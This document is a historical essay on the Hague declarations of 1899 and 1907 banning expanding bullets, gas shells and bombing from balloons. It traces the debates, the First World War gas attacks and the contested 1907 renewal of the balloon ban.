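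A debate at an 1874 conference in Brussels supports this explanation. Sweden proposed banning soft lead bullets, which also expanded in the body, but the Prussian delegate objected that most continental armies used them and that replacing them would be too expensive. By 1899 those armies had switched to jacketed bullets for other reasons, and their governments were ready to call expansion inhumane. A Dutch delegate also told Ardagh privately that his country's colonial troops were happy with fully jacketed bullets, which could pass through stockades and jungle cover, though he may have said so only to win Britain over.

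None of this shows that the majority was insincere. Switzerland, which raised the matter, had no colonies and little reason to compete with Britain. Most likely, the bullet came up for discussion because its wounds caused horror, and the ban won a large majority because the states that voted for it gave up little. Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy, and Sweden and Norway all voted for the bullet ban but against the ban on automatic rifles, which their own armies might one day want.

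Ardagh simplified Britain's motives. The declaration would have bound Britain only in wars with other contracting powers, so Britain could have signed it and still fired dum-dums on the Indian frontier. Ardagh knew this, and wrote in a memorandum of June 1899 that he would have been content to accept the ban on those terms, but doubted whether the current British bullet was good enough even for "civilized warfare". Britain therefore wanted to keep the option of using expanding bullets against Europeans. It may also have feared that signing would discredit their use in the colonies, even though the treaty allowed it.

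### Britain accepts both bans

The bullet ban affected Britain before Britain agreed to it. When war with the Boers broke out in October 1899, the army went back to a fully jacketed bullet, partly because its latest expanding bullet sometimes left its jacket in the barrel. But Sir Edmond Elles, a British military delegate to the Second Conference, wrote in 1907 that the government had thought it necessary to abolish the dum-dum and a similar bullet because of the declaration, although it had refused to sign. He took this as proof that a ban with enough signatures puts pressure on states that have not signed it.

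In August 1907 Britain accepted both declarations, and Portugal accepted the one on bullets. The United States was now alone in rejecting either. General Davis, an American delegate, tried to reopen the bullet question by proposing a text much like Crozier's. Beernaert ruled that the question was not on the programme, and that no state had given the year's notice required to withdraw from the declaration. Davis replied that the United States could not withdraw from a declaration it had never signed. Beernaert answered that the conference of 1899 had unanimously rejected Crozier's text and that Crozier himself had then signed the declaration. The ruling stood, although Hull checked the official record and found both statements false.

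### Gas at Ypres

Germany tested the limits of the gas declaration early in the First World War. In October 1914, its artillery fired shells at Neuve-Chapelle that contained shrapnel balls packed in an irritant powder. Because the shrapnel gave the shells a second purpose, Germany could claim that spreading gas was not their "sole object". The French apparently did not notice the irritant.

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tons of chlorine into the French lines, where the soldiers had no gas masks. Those who could escape did, leaving a gap several miles wide, which the Germans had too few reserves to exploit. Estimates of the death toll range from under 1,000 to 5,000.

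Germany's defenders correctly pointed out that a cylinder is not a projectile, and argued that the attack had therefore not broken the declaration. Scheine probably mentioned only projectiles because he was speaking to naval officers about explosives for shells. But nearly all the supporters' arguments against gas shells applied to cylinders too, including the comparison with poisoned water and the cruelty of asphyxiation. The Hague rules on land warfare separately prohibited "poison or poisoned weapons", so the argument about cylinders did not settle whether the attack was legal. Germany also accused France of using gas first, because French troops had fired tear-gas grenades in 1914.

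Britain released chlorine from cylinders at Loos in September 1915, in what it called retaliation. Cylinders depended on the wind, which blew some of the gas back over British troops, and both sides soon preferred shells. In 1916 French and German guns at Verdun fired shells filled with lethal gas. These were projectiles and carried no shrapnel, so the earlier arguments that cylinders and shrapnel shells fell outside the ban did not apply to them.

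Under its general participation clause, the declaration stopped being binding once a country that had not joined it entered the war, as the United States did in April 1917. Three months later Germany began firing mustard gas, which caused most British gas casualties of the war. Mahan's vote had removed the legal ban for the last part of the war, but the armies were already ignoring it.

The war also provided some of the evidence that Mahan had said was missing in 1899. About 2 per cent of American gas casualties died, compared with about a quarter of the casualties from other weapons. By that measure gas was more humane, as Mahan had thought possible. But the Americans arrived after armies had developed masks, and mustard gas disabled far more men than it killed. The French troops at Ypres in 1915 had no masks and faced chlorine rather than mustard gas.

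### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

After the war, governments closed these gaps with the Geneva Protocol of June 1925, which banned the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices". This covered cylinders, sprays and bombs as well as shells, whether or not spreading gas was their only purpose. The protocol also banned bacteriological warfare before any army had practised it on a large scale, as the 1899 declaration had done with gas shells.

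The protocol still had no inspections, and it did not prohibit making or storing gas. Many governments, including those of Britain and France, reserved the right to use gas against states outside the treaty or against an enemy that used it first, so for them the protocol was a promise not to use gas first against other parties. The United States signed in 1925 but did not ratify until 1975.

Italy had already ratified the protocol when its aircraft sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopians in 1935–36. In the Second World War the European armies had large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other on the battlefield, probably more from fear of retaliation than from respect for the protocol. White's fear of gas attacks on towns came true in 1988, when Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed as many as 5,000 people, most of them civilians.

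States finally banned the possession of chemical weapons in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The convention also provides for verification, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium notes in *Historical overview of international humanitarian law and weapons rules*.

### The bullet rule today

Armies have observed the ban on expanding bullets much better than the ban on gas, although each side in the First World War accused the other of using such bullets. Duerr reproduces a German postcard accusing the French of using the "infamous" dum-dum bullet.

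Crozier's warning about crueller substitutes proved partly right. The pointed bullets that armies adopted after 1903 had complete jackets and so complied with the declaration, but they tended to tumble inside the body. W. F. Stevenson, a British military surgeon, wrote in 1914 that the German version could cause grievous wounds by tumbling. Britain's own pointed bullet of 1910 had a light filling in the tip, which made it heavier at the back and likely to tumble, whether or not its designers intended that. Ardagh had predicted in 1899 that inventors would find a bullet that complied with the wording of the ban and still caused a severe enough wound.

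The International Committee of the Red Cross lists the ban on expanding bullets as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, adopted in 1998, made using these bullets in international wars a war crime, in words taken almost directly from the 1899 declaration. In 2010 the court's members extended the crime to civil wars.

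The United States still disagrees. Chas shows that the American military's law of war manual permits expanding bullets unless they are designed to cause unnecessary suffering, and cites Crozier's complaint about the lack of evidence. American officials reviewed the question in 2013 and again concluded that customary law contains no separate ban.

The declaration applies only to war, and many police forces use expanding bullets, partly because they are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit a bystander. British defenders of the dum-dum made a similar argument in the 1890s, calling it merciful because it would injure only one man.

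## The five-year ban on bombs from balloons

The conference turned only one of the weapon bans in the Russian programme into a treaty. Russia had asked states to stop throwing projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by any similar means". Every delegation agreed, but only for five years.

### Balloons in war before 1899

By 1899 armies had used balloons for more than a century, almost always for observation. Riches's *Balloons* dates the first military flight to 26 June 1794, when a French captain, Coutelle, spent ten hours watching Austrian troops at the Battle of Fleurus. Observers could send written reports down the mooring cable in sandbags. In the American Civil War, Union observers used the telegraph instead. In Cuba in 1898, an American balloon floated directly above the troops it was scouting for, which showed the Spanish where to fire even though the jungle hid the men.

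These were captive balloons, held by cable above the army's own side, so a bomb dropped from one would have landed on friendly troops. To bomb the enemy, an army had to release a free balloon and let the wind carry it, or find a way to steer it.

Russia was the first to try to build a steerable balloon. M. W. Royse, who studied the law of air warfare at Columbia University, writes in *Aerial Bombardment* (1928) that a German named Leppig offered the Tsar a balloon during Napoleon's invasion of 1812. It would carry 50 soldiers and a load of explosives, and giant wings would propel it. *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, reports that the machine collapsed as it left its hangar and that the final version rose only 12 or 13 metres.

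Austria tried free balloons while besieging Venice in 1849. Riches writes that the Austrians built 200 small hot-air balloons, each with a 30-pound bomb that a time fuse would release over the city. They hoped to frighten the Venetians into surrender. In his account the bombs hurt nobody, the Venetians soon lost their fear, and the Austrians exaggerated the damage. Royse says the wind changed and blew the balloons back over the Austrian lines, but he also cites an Austrian veteran who remembered most of them falling into the sea.

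The fuses explain much of the failure. Suppose the target is three miles downwind in a 10-mile-an-hour wind, so the attackers set the fuse for 18 minutes. If the wind rises to 12 miles an hour, the balloon will travel 3.6 miles in that time, and the bomb will fall more than half a mile past the target. If the wind instead shifts by 20 degrees at the same speed, the bomb will land about a mile to one side.

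A crew on board could have waited until they were over the target to drop bombs, but they could not have chosen their course or flown home against the wind. During the siege of Paris in 1870–71, 64 balloons left the city with 91 passengers, and no balloon managed to fly in. Apart from some unsuccessful trials in 1854, Royse found no record of anyone experimenting with bombs from balloons in the half-century before the conference.

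### Airships under construction

An airship, or dirigible, is a powered balloon that can be steered. Its engine must be strong enough to make headway against the wind but light enough for the balloon to lift. Two French officers, Charles Renard and Arthur Krebs, flew the airship *La France* in 1884 and returned to their starting point. It ran on batteries, as the French submarine *Gymnote* did four years later.

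Later builders used petrol engines, which were lighter but had to run close to a large bag of hydrogen. In 1897 a German airship exploded in the air, killing both men on board. That November an aluminium airship designed by David Schwarz rose to 800 feet. It was 156 feet long and had a 12-horsepower engine, which stopped while the airship was flying into a strong wind. The mechanic lost control and came down, and the wind soon destroyed the airship on the ground.

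In May 1899, the month the conference opened, Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian living in Paris, was flying his second airship over the city when it collapsed. He flew his third in November. In Germany, Count Ferdinand von Zeppelin had founded a company in 1898 and was building a much larger airship with a rigid metal frame.

Winged flying machines were further off. The American scientist Samuel Langley had flown a steam-driven model more than half a mile in 1896, and the US Army had granted him $50,000 to build one that could carry a man. The French War Ministry had recently stopped paying for a similar project.

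Beernaert, the president of the First Commission, recalled in 1912 that many delegates had thought steerable flight impossible. The Russians seem to have taken it more seriously, and Royse suspects they proposed the ban because other countries were overtaking them. Russia had ordered an airship from a French firm in 1886 but rejected it as deficient. Schwarz had built his first metal airship in St Petersburg, where it failed during inflation, and then moved to Germany and built one that flew. In 1898 Russia's leading expert on flight, Colonel Kovanko, said a practical airship lacked only a small, powerful engine. When Captain Mahan of the United States remarked at The Hague that no aerial bomb existed yet, Colonel Gilinsky of Russia answered that Britain and several other countries were studying the idea.

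All this shows that Russian officers knew what other countries were building, but Royse cites no Russian document giving this as the reason for the proposal. Still, his theory fits the Russian programme's general aim of avoiding the cost of new weapons that richer states would get first. It also fits the debate, in which Russia held out for a long ban after the other powers had settled for a short one.

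### The vote for a permanent ban

The military subcommission discussed the proposal on 29 May. In the speech that Hull translates, General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands warned that chemists were making possible what had seemed incredible until recently. He said armies might soon drop harmful gases or sleeping drugs from balloons and disable whole groups of soldiers at once. He thought such attacks resembled treachery because soldiers could not guard against them, and he asked the delegates to "be chivalrous even in the manner of making war". Gilinsky said only that the existing means of injuring an enemy were sufficient.

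The German jurist Christian Meurer later ridiculed the charge of treachery, because treachery requires deceit and a balloon floating over an army in daylight deceives nobody. Soldiers could not guard against long-range artillery any more than against balloons. Den Beer Poortugael had a better point about gas, since the later ban on gas shells covered only projectiles and would not have applied to a balloon that sprayed gas.

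The Germans raised two points about the wording that anticipated the final text. They asked whether the ban would be permanent or last for a fixed period, such as the five years proposed for rifles. Colonel von Schwarzhoff also wanted "similar means" to cover only new methods not yet invented.

Hull writes that the subcommission then voted almost unanimously for a permanent ban, and that Captain Crozier of the United States voted with the majority. Royse names France, Britain and Romania as the opponents and says they favoured Crozier's plan for a five-year ban. If Hull's order of events is right, Crozier had not yet proposed that plan.

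The British public learned nothing official about this. On 5 June John Dillon, an Irish member of parliament, asked in the House of Commons what position the British delegate had taken on dropping explosives from balloons. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Arthur Balfour replied for the government that the conference had agreed to keep its proceedings secret.

### Crozier's argument

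On 7 June, a little over a week after the debate, Crozier asked the subcommission to reconsider its vote and limit the ban to five years. The president ruled that the question now belonged to the full commission, so Crozier repeated his proposal there on 22 June. His argument had three steps:

1. The balloons of 1899 could not be steered and could carry very little. They would drop small amounts of explosive on whatever they happened to pass over, and these would fall "like useless hailstones" on soldiers and civilians alike. It was right to forbid this for the present.
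2. Someone might invent a balloon that could reach a critical point on the battlefield at a critical moment. Such a weapon might decide the battle there and spare everyone who was somewhere else.
3. The delegates had no experience of such weapons, so a permanent ban would mean acting in the dark. They should decide only as far as their knowledge went. If better balloons turned out to have the same faults, there would still be time to extend the ban.

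In the full commission he added that existing balloons could destroy a church as easily as a battery, and that better ones might make wars shorter and cheaper.

General Mounier of France and General Ardagh of Britain supported Crozier. Mounier worried about civilians, but he thought that improved balloons might become a "practical and lawful means" of war. Gilinsky failed to get a ban of at least ten years, then accepted five so that the vote would be unanimous. The full conference adopted the ban on 21 July, again unanimously.

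Hull and Royse, who both worked from the official proceedings, show Crozier asking for the five-year limit. A. Pearce Higgins, who wrote a commentary on the two conferences, reported the opposite. The Lieber Institute quotes his statement that Crozier made a "strenuous attempt" to have the ban made permanent. Crozier's first vote, for a permanent ban, may have misled Higgins.

### Would better balloons have spared civilians?

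The first step of Crozier's argument was sound, and nobody disputed it. The second relied on two assumptions.

He assumed that a balloon that could reach its target could also hit it. But a bomb keeps the forward speed of the airship that drops it. From 3,000 feet it takes about 14 seconds to fall, if we ignore air resistance, so the crew of an airship moving at 30 miles an hour must release it some 600 feet before the target. To get this right, they must know both their height and their speed over the ground. If they think they are moving at 30 miles an hour but a headwind has slowed them to 20, the bomb will fall about 200 feet short, which in a town could mean hitting the wrong house.

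Crozier also assumed that commanders would use greater accuracy to spare civilians. He imagined a balloon above a battlefield, where enemy troops are the obvious target. But an airship that could be steered to a critical point on the battlefield could also fly past it to a city beyond the range of any gun, and its commander might choose to bomb the city instead. The Austrians had deliberately attacked the people of Venice, and failed to harm them only because their balloons were so poor. With better balloons, they would probably have killed many Venetians.

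Crozier told the subcommission that when it declined to restrict a weapon, it had wished to protect the weapon's "efficacy", "even at the risk of increasing suffering". If he was right, governments would probably judge airships the same way and bomb cities if they thought it would help them win.

In the third step, he treated a permanent ban as one that could never end, but the declarations on gas and bullets had no expiry date and still let any state withdraw on a year's notice. A permanent balloon ban could have had the same clause. The choice between five years and permanence mostly determined who would have to act once airships became useful. A government that wanted to bomb from the air would have had to announce its withdrawal from a permanent ban and take the blame. With a five-year ban, it could wait for the ban to expire, and the states that wanted to keep the rule would have to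 negotiate a new treaty.

Crozier was right that the delegates knew very little, however, and the limit probably helped to win over France and Britain.

Royse thinks experiments with winged aircraft in America probably influenced Crozier. Crozier was an ordnance officer, and the US Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification funded Langley's flying machine. But the proceedings do not mention winged aircraft, and Crozier spoke only of balloons.

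### Why every state agreed

Royse concluded that states were willing to give up bombing from balloons because it did not work. Crozier wrote in his official report that balloons were too inaccurate for the damage they did to give the side using them any "practical advantage". Another American delegate, Seth Low, made the same point in a magazine article that October, and added that the United States had been glad to join a declaration limited to five years. The French jurist Albert de Lapradelle thought the delegates had agreed so easily because they were sure the danger was imaginary.

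The first vote is harder to explain in this way. Almost all the delegates, including Crozier, were at first willing to ban aerial bombing permanently, and "similar means" would have covered steerable airships as well as free balloons. They may have believed that airships were impossible, as Beernaert remembered, or they may have been willing to give up a weapon that might one day work. The second seems less likely, because support for a permanent ban collapsed once Crozier described a balloon that could win a battle, and only Russia argued for a ban longer than five years.

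Concern for civilians also played a part. Mounier and Crozier both raised it, and bombs dropped from free balloons would have hit people at random. But acting on this concern in 1899 required no military sacrifice, because the weapon was useless to armies.

### The text of the declaration

In the ICRC's English text, *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*, the parties agree to a five-year ban on the "launching" of projectiles and explosives from balloons or by "other new methods of a ...".

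The word "launching" limited the ban to use. States could still build airships, arm them and practise dropping bombs on their own land. On 18 November 1899, less than four months after the signing, *Balloons in Warfare* in New Zealand's Waikato Argus reported on deliberately vague accounts of such experiments. According to the article, small balloons could carry explosive charges that a distant operator released by wireless, supposedly into a space of little more than an acre. That accuracy is hard to believe, since a wireless signal could release a bomb but could not stop the wind from blowing the balloon off course. The article welcomed the Hague ban on this method for at least five years, but the ban applied only in war, so the experiments were legal.

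The ban applied to all targets, troops in the field as well as people in cities, so it also ruled out the kind of attack that Crozier thought might be humane. Observing from the air and shooting at balloons from the ground remained legal.

The phrase "other new methods of a similar nature" extended the ban to airships and winged aircraft. It may also have covered kites, since Gilinsky had told the commission about experiments with kites for use in war. The word "new" excluded older weapons such as mortars, whose shells also fall on their targets from above.

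The delegates had rejected the ban on "new" firearms partly because nobody could separate a new gun from an improved old one. They accepted the word "new" in the balloon ban without much trouble. No army had a working method of bombing from the air, so there was no older version to confuse with a new one. Banning a weapon early avoids this problem, but only until armies start to use it.

Like the other two declarations, this one bound only contracting powers, contained the general participation clause, and allowed a state to withdraw on a year's notice without affecting the obligations of the others. A state that had not signed could join later by writing to the Dutch government.

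### When the five years began

The drafters did not specify when the five years would begin. Hull counted from the signing on 29 July 1899, so he had the ban expiring on 29 July 1904. The Dutch government, which keeps the original treaty, counts from the first ratifications. Its treaty database, Verdragenbank, dates the ban from 4 September 1900 to 4 September 1905 in *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. The Swedish legal site lagen.nu gives the same final date in *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*.

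The Dutch dates make more sense. No state was legally bound by the ban before September 1900, so by Hull's count the five-year ban would have been in force for less than four years.

### Ratifications and Britain's absence

Every state at the conference except Britain signed the balloon ban. This is odd because Britain had supported the five-year limit and no delegation had voted against the final text. Neither Hull nor Royse explains why Britain didn't sign. Britain later joined the declarations on gas and bullets, but by then the balloon ban had expired.

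Scott (1915), in *The Hague Conventions and Declarations of 1899 and 1907*, lists 24 ratifications:

| Date of ratification | States |
|---|---|
| 4 September 1900 | Austria-Hungary, Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Persia, Portugal, Romania, Russia, Siam, Spain, Sweden and Norway, the United States |
| October to December 1900 | Japan, Montenegro, Switzerland |
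| April to July 1901 | Greece, Mexico, Serbia, Luxembourg |
| 21 November 1904 | China |

Turkey signed but never ratified. The Verdragenbank database matches Scott on every state except the United States, which it lists as having only signed. This is probably a gap in the database, because the Senate approved the declaration in February 1900, the president ratified it in April, and the American government deposited the ratification with the Dutch on 4 September.

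The term ended on the same day for everyone, however late they had joined. China's obligation therefore lasted less than ten months.

Every great power except Britain was a party, but none of them had to observe the ban in a war that involved Britain.

This may explain a puzzling answer that the French jurist Paul Fauchille gave in 1903. Santos-Dumont had offered his airships to the French government for military use, and a Paris newspaper asked Fauchille what balloons could legally do in war. *Military Balloons*, a New Zealand newspaper's summary of the interview, reports that he said they had the right to discharge projectiles as long as they did not injure neutrals. But France had ratified the ban three years earlier, and it still had two years to run. Fauchille's answer would have been correct for a war with Britain but wrong for a war with Germany. The summary does not mention the ban,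 so he may have been describing the general law, or the newspaper may have left out a qualification.

### The Russo-Japanese War

The Russo-Japanese War, from February 1904 to September 1905, was the only major war between contracting powers during the ban's five years. The declarations did not apply to the Boer War, or to the foreign expedition against the Boxer rising in China, which had not yet ratified them.

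Russia had ratified on 4 September 1900 and Japan on 6 October. The ban would have stopped binding them if an outside power had joined the fighting, but none did. By the Dutch dates, the ban covered almost the entire war, expiring the day before the two countries signed their peace treaty on 5 September 1905. By Hull's count, it expired less than six months after the war began, and both sides were free to bomb from the air for the rest of the war, more than a year.

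Neither did so, even in the period that, by Hull's count, the ban did not cover. This is weak evidence that the ban restrained them, because neither had an airship. Both armies used tethered balloons for observation, but these could not have reached the enemy.

The Japanese could have tried free balloons against Port Arthur, the Russian naval base in Manchuria that they besieged for months in 1904, but they had a much better weapon. Their 11-inch howitzers fired shells of about 480 pounds, sixteen times the weight of the bombs the Austrians had sent towards Venice. In December the Japanese captured a hill overlooking the harbour, and observers there directed the howitzers' fire onto the Russian warships.

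## Why the balloon ban lapsed and was only partly renewed in 1907

The balloon ban expired on 4 September 1905, at the end of its five-year term, without any government having to withdraw from it. Both the Dutch government and Higgins, in *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences concerning the Laws*, give this date. The ban's supporters needed a new treaty to renew it, and for almost two years they had no conference at which to propose one.

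A second conference could have met before the ban expired. In September 1904 the Interparliamentary Union, an association of members of parliament from many countries, asked President Theodore Roosevelt to call one, and his secretary of state sent out a circular the next month. But Russia and Japan were at war, and according to Hull the great powers thought it was too early. After the war the Tsar asked Roosevelt to let him issue the invitations instead. Russia sent them in April 1906, but the American republics were holding a conference that year, so the Second Conference did not open until June 1907. The delegates took up balloons on 7 August, 23 months after the ban expired.

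### What flew between 1900 and 1907

Count von Zeppelin's first airship flew over Lake Constance on 2 July 1900, two months before the ban took effect. It was 420 feet long, carried five people and stayed up for about 18 minutes. He flew it twice more, ran out of money and dismantled it. A storm wrecked his second airship on the ground in January 1906. The third flew that October with eleven people on board, and in September 1907, while the conference was still meeting, it stayed in the air for nearly eight hours.

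In France, the sugar refiners Paul and Pierre Lebaudy paid for a smaller airship designed by the engineer Henri Julliot. It first flew in November 1902, and a year later it flew more than 30 miles to central Paris. The French army tested a rebuilt version in 1905. Royse writes in *Aerial Bombardment* that French trials that year showed that airships could drop bombs. The Lebaudys then built *La Patrie* for the army, and it first flew on 16 November 1906.

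The speeds in the table are approximate.

| Aircraft | First flight | Miles an hour | People on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeppelin's first airship | July 1900 | 17 | 5 |
| First Lebaudy airship | November 1902 | 25 | 2 to 4 |
| Wright brothers' third aeroplane | June 1905 | 38 | 1 |
| Zeppelin's third airship | October 1906 | 25 | 11 |
| Santos-Dumont's aeroplane | October 1906 | 25 | 1 |
| *La Patrie* | November 1906 | 28 | 6 |

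Hull reports that *La Patrie* flew at 31 leagues an hour with the wind and 18 against it. A league is two and a half miles or more, so he probably meant miles. That would fit an airship with a speed of about 25 miles an hour in a light wind.

*La Patrie* could carry about 2,800 pounds. If crew, fuel and reserve ballast took up two-thirds of that, it could still carry about thirty bombs the size of those Austria sent towards Venice in 1849. Unlike the Austrian balloons, it could take them to a chosen place and return.

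Aeroplanes could not yet do this. On 5 October 1905 Wilbur Wright flew 24 miles in 39 minutes over a field in Ohio, but the machine carried only its pilot. The brothers then stopped flying for more than two years to protect their secrets while they looked for a buyer. The American War Department had turned them down, and in the summer of 1907 Wilbur was in Paris trying to sell to the French. The longest flight seen in Europe was Santos-Dumont's 722 feet in November 1906. The delegates at The Hague therefore argued mainly about airships, although any renewal of the 1899 wording would cover aeroplanes too.

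### What the armies owned

France had the lead in airships. In July 1907 the prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, flew over Paris in *La Patrie* with his war minister. A cable in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past reported that a pipe burst and slightly scalded him, but that he thought the machine marvellous. The French budget commission had just voted £200,000 for more airships of the same type, enough for nearly twenty at the price Hull gives, about $50,000 each. The battleship *Dreadnought* had cost about nine times that sum.

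The German army had its own small airship, designed by Major Gross of its balloon battalion and first flown that summer. *The Military Dirigible* describes his second airship, which made a 13-hour round trip from Berlin in September 1908. The army did not buy a Zeppelin until after the conference, so the Lieber Institute exaggerates in crediting Germany with a significant fleet of airships in 1907.

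No other great power had a working military airship when the conference voted in August. The British army's first, *Nulli Secundus*, flew on 10 September. The US Army had set up an aeronautical office on 1 August, with one officer and two men. Italy was building an airship, and Spanish army engineers were testing one. Russia was expanding its air service but soon had to buy from the Lebaudys. Japan and Austria-Hungary had no military airships.

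### The Belgian proposal

In the House of Commons on 19 April 1907, the Liberal member Sir Charles Dilke asked whether the government had a policy on the expired ban, given that the powers might no longer be unanimous and that a new agreement would be hard to enforce. The prime minister, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, replied that he thought it better to say nothing about renewal before the conference (Hansard, 1907). He added that the army and navy were both watching developments, but only the War Office was doing experiments.

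Russia had included the ban in the programme of the Second Conference, and Belgium formally proposed renewing it for another five years. The Belgian delegate said that renewal would refute the claim that states had accepted the ban in 1899 only because balloons were useless at the time. This argument was risky because a refusal to renew would seem to confirm the claim.

Lord Reay supported the proposal for Britain. He asked whether it was not enough for nations to fight on land and at sea, without adding the air. He also wanted to start limiting military spending, and thought this would be easier with a weapon that governments had hardly begun to buy.

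Reay was right that states find it easier to give up a weapon before they have spent much on it. But the proposal would not have stopped anyone from spending, because, like the 1899 declaration, it banned only use. An airship was also cheap by naval standards, which made it attractive to a country that could not afford to compete with Britain in battleships.

Louis Renault, the French delegate and a leading international lawyer, opposed renewal. He said it was already unlawful to bombard a church or hospital, and lawful to destroy an arsenal or barracks, whether with a cannon or from a balloon. Aerial navigation was advancing so fast that France would not give up the benefit of discoveries that did not make war less humane. Captain Crozier, an American delegate, had made a similar case for a short ban in 1899, but the American delegates in 1907 had no instructions on the subject and supported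 the British.

Hull puts the subcommission vote at 29 to 6 in favour, and Higgins puts it at 28 to 6. France, Russia, Spain, Argentina, Persia and Montenegro voted against. Germany and Romania voted in favour on condition that everyone else did, so their votes lapsed.

Germany risked nothing by giving a conditional yes, since France had already spoken against the ban. The German jurist Christian Meurer, whom Royse cites, thought his government's answer was a politely disguised refusal. Officially, Germany said the ban made sense only if all the powers accepted it. Both explanations may be true. A government that wanted airships had no reason to take the blame for opposing the ban when France was willing to do so.

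### The Russian and Italian alternatives

Russia proposed to replace the temporary ban on all bombing from the air with a permanent but much narrower one that would protect only undefended towns, villages, houses and buildings. Soldiers, forts and defended cities would become lawful targets.

Count Tornielli of Italy offered a version in two articles, and the Russian delegate, Tcharykow, accepted its principle:

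1. Only a balloon that could be steered and had a military crew would be allowed to drop projectiles or explosives.
2. Military balloons would have to obey the same restrictions on bombardment as armies and fleets, as far as the new method of fighting allowed.

The first article would have banned drifting balloons and allowed airships, following Crozier's idea that steering would make bombing less indiscriminate. The German delegate objected that a crew could also drop bombs from a balloon that could not be steered, and that steering had nothing to do with releasing a projectile. He was right that steering does not improve a crew's aim, but it does make some difference, because a drifting balloon may never pass over its target.

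At his request the delegates voted on the articles separately. They passed the first by 21 votes to 8 with 6 abstentions, and the second by 31 to 1 with 3 abstentions.

In one sitting, the subcommission voted both to ban all bombing from the air and to regulate how airships could carry it out. The votes are compatible if the delegates wanted a permanent rule for when the ban expired or for wars in which it did not apply. They may also have expected the countries with airships to refuse the ban and accept, at most, a weaker rule.

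### The change to Article 25

France offered a narrower rule than the balloon ban. Article 25 of the 1899 regulations on land warfare already prohibited the bombardment of undefended towns, villages, houses and buildings. On 14 August 1907 the French delegation proposed inserting "by any means whatsoever", so that the article would cover bombs from the air as well as shells. The full commission accepted this, and Hull writes that the Russian and Italian proposals were then unnecessary.

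Unlike the balloon declaration, the addition had no expiry date and was acceptable to the countries with airships. France gave up nothing by proposing it, since Renault had argued that airships should be subject to the same rules as guns.

But the new Article 25 protected far less than the 1899 balloon declaration. The declaration prohibited an airship crew from bombing a column of infantry, a fortress or an open village. Of these, Article 25 protected only the village.

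The word "undefended" also suited armies better than aircraft. An army can march into a town that offers no resistance, so shelling it first serves no military purpose. An airship cannot occupy a town, but it may have a good military reason to bomb an undefended one far behind the front if the town contains a rifle factory. The delegates addressed this problem for ships, which also attack places they cannot occupy, in a separate convention that allowed a fleet to destroy military works, depots and workshops in an undefended port. They wrote no such exception into Article 25, although Renault had spoken as if arsenals and barracks were always lawful targets. They also did not say whether a few guns or a garrison on the outskirts made a whole city "defended".

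### The vote of 17 August

The balloon declaration reached the full conference on 17 August, at the same sitting as the British resolution on armaments. Sir Edward Fry moved to replace the five-year term with one lasting until the end of the Third Peace Conference, which the delegates expected to meet in about seven or eight years. The conference accepted his amendment by 28 votes to 8, with 8 abstentions, and then adopted the declaration by 29 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions.

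Higgins took these as votes on two rival texts, one British and one Belgian, and remarked that the less popular one had become the treaty. Hull's more plausible account is that the delegates voted first on Fry's wording and then on the whole declaration as amended. Renault also gave 29 to 8 as the vote on the declaration when he presented the Final Act in October. He explained that the drafting committee had included a text without unanimous support only after checking that the states opposed to it did not object to its inclusion.

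Japan abstained. Its delegates said the great military powers were not unanimous, so Japan saw little use in binding itself to some of them when it would have to keep studying and perfecting air warfare because of the others.

Russia, Japan's most recent enemy, had voted against the declaration, so the ban would not have applied in a war between them. Signing would therefore not have put Japan at a disadvantage against Russia. But it would not have saved Japan any money either, because Japan would still have needed airships and trained crews for such a war. With the strongest air powers outside the ban, other states had little to gain from joining.

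### Who signed

The British government published the text and signatures in *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (UK Treaty Series, 1910). The declaration applies for a different period but keeps the 1899 rule and its conditions.

Of the 44 states at the conference, 27 signed. This table compares the signatures with the vote in August. Hull names only the states that voted against or abstained, so the 29 in favour are the rest.

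| Vote on 17 August | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| In favour (29) | Austria-Hungary, Belgium, Bolivia, Brazil, Britain, Bulgaria, China, Cuba, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Greece, Haiti, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Panama, Portugal, El Salvador, Siam, Switzerland, Turkey, United States, Uruguay | Denmark, Guatemala, Italy, Nicaragua, Paraguay, Serbia |
| Against (8) | Argentina, Persia | France, Germany, Montenegro, Romania, Russia, Spain |
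| Abstained (7) | Colombia, Peru | Chile, Japan, Mexico, Sweden, Venezuela |

Eight states voted against renewing the ban in 1907. France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan did not sign the renewal, though all five had ratified the 1899 ban. Britain, the United States and Austria-Hungary were the only great powers that signed. Short accounts of the ban often name only France and Germany as the countries that refused it.

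The 1907 conference adopted the proposal by a large majority, and Britain, which had stayed out of the first declaration, joined this one. Royse is therefore mistaken when he writes of the proposal's "final rejection". But France, Germany and Russia did not join, and the ban would not apply to a war involving any of them. A war among the European great powers was almost certain to involve at least one.

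### The growing usefulness of airships

The simplest explanation for these refusals is that bombing from the air had become possible. France, Germany and Russia had accepted the ban in 1899, when nobody could do it. By 1907 France had an airship that could reach a target and return, and Renault admitted that his government did not want to lose the benefit of such inventions.

Aircraft had not yet proved useful in war, though, and France had refused the ban because of what airships might soon be able to do. Hansard (1909) records a British minister saying two years later that aircraft could not yet do anything in war with enough certainty. In November 1907, for example, the French airship *La Patrie* flew about 150 miles to its new base at Verdun, near the German frontier. A week later a gale tore it away from some 200 soldiers who were holding it down, and it drifted unmanned across Britain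 and Ireland before disappearing over the Atlantic.

To explain why the states divided as they did, we need to know which governments expected to do the bombing, not only how useful airships were. Every government had read the same reports about *La Patrie*. If airships were becoming a serious weapon, France had a reason to keep them, and countries that might be bombed had a reason to outlaw them.

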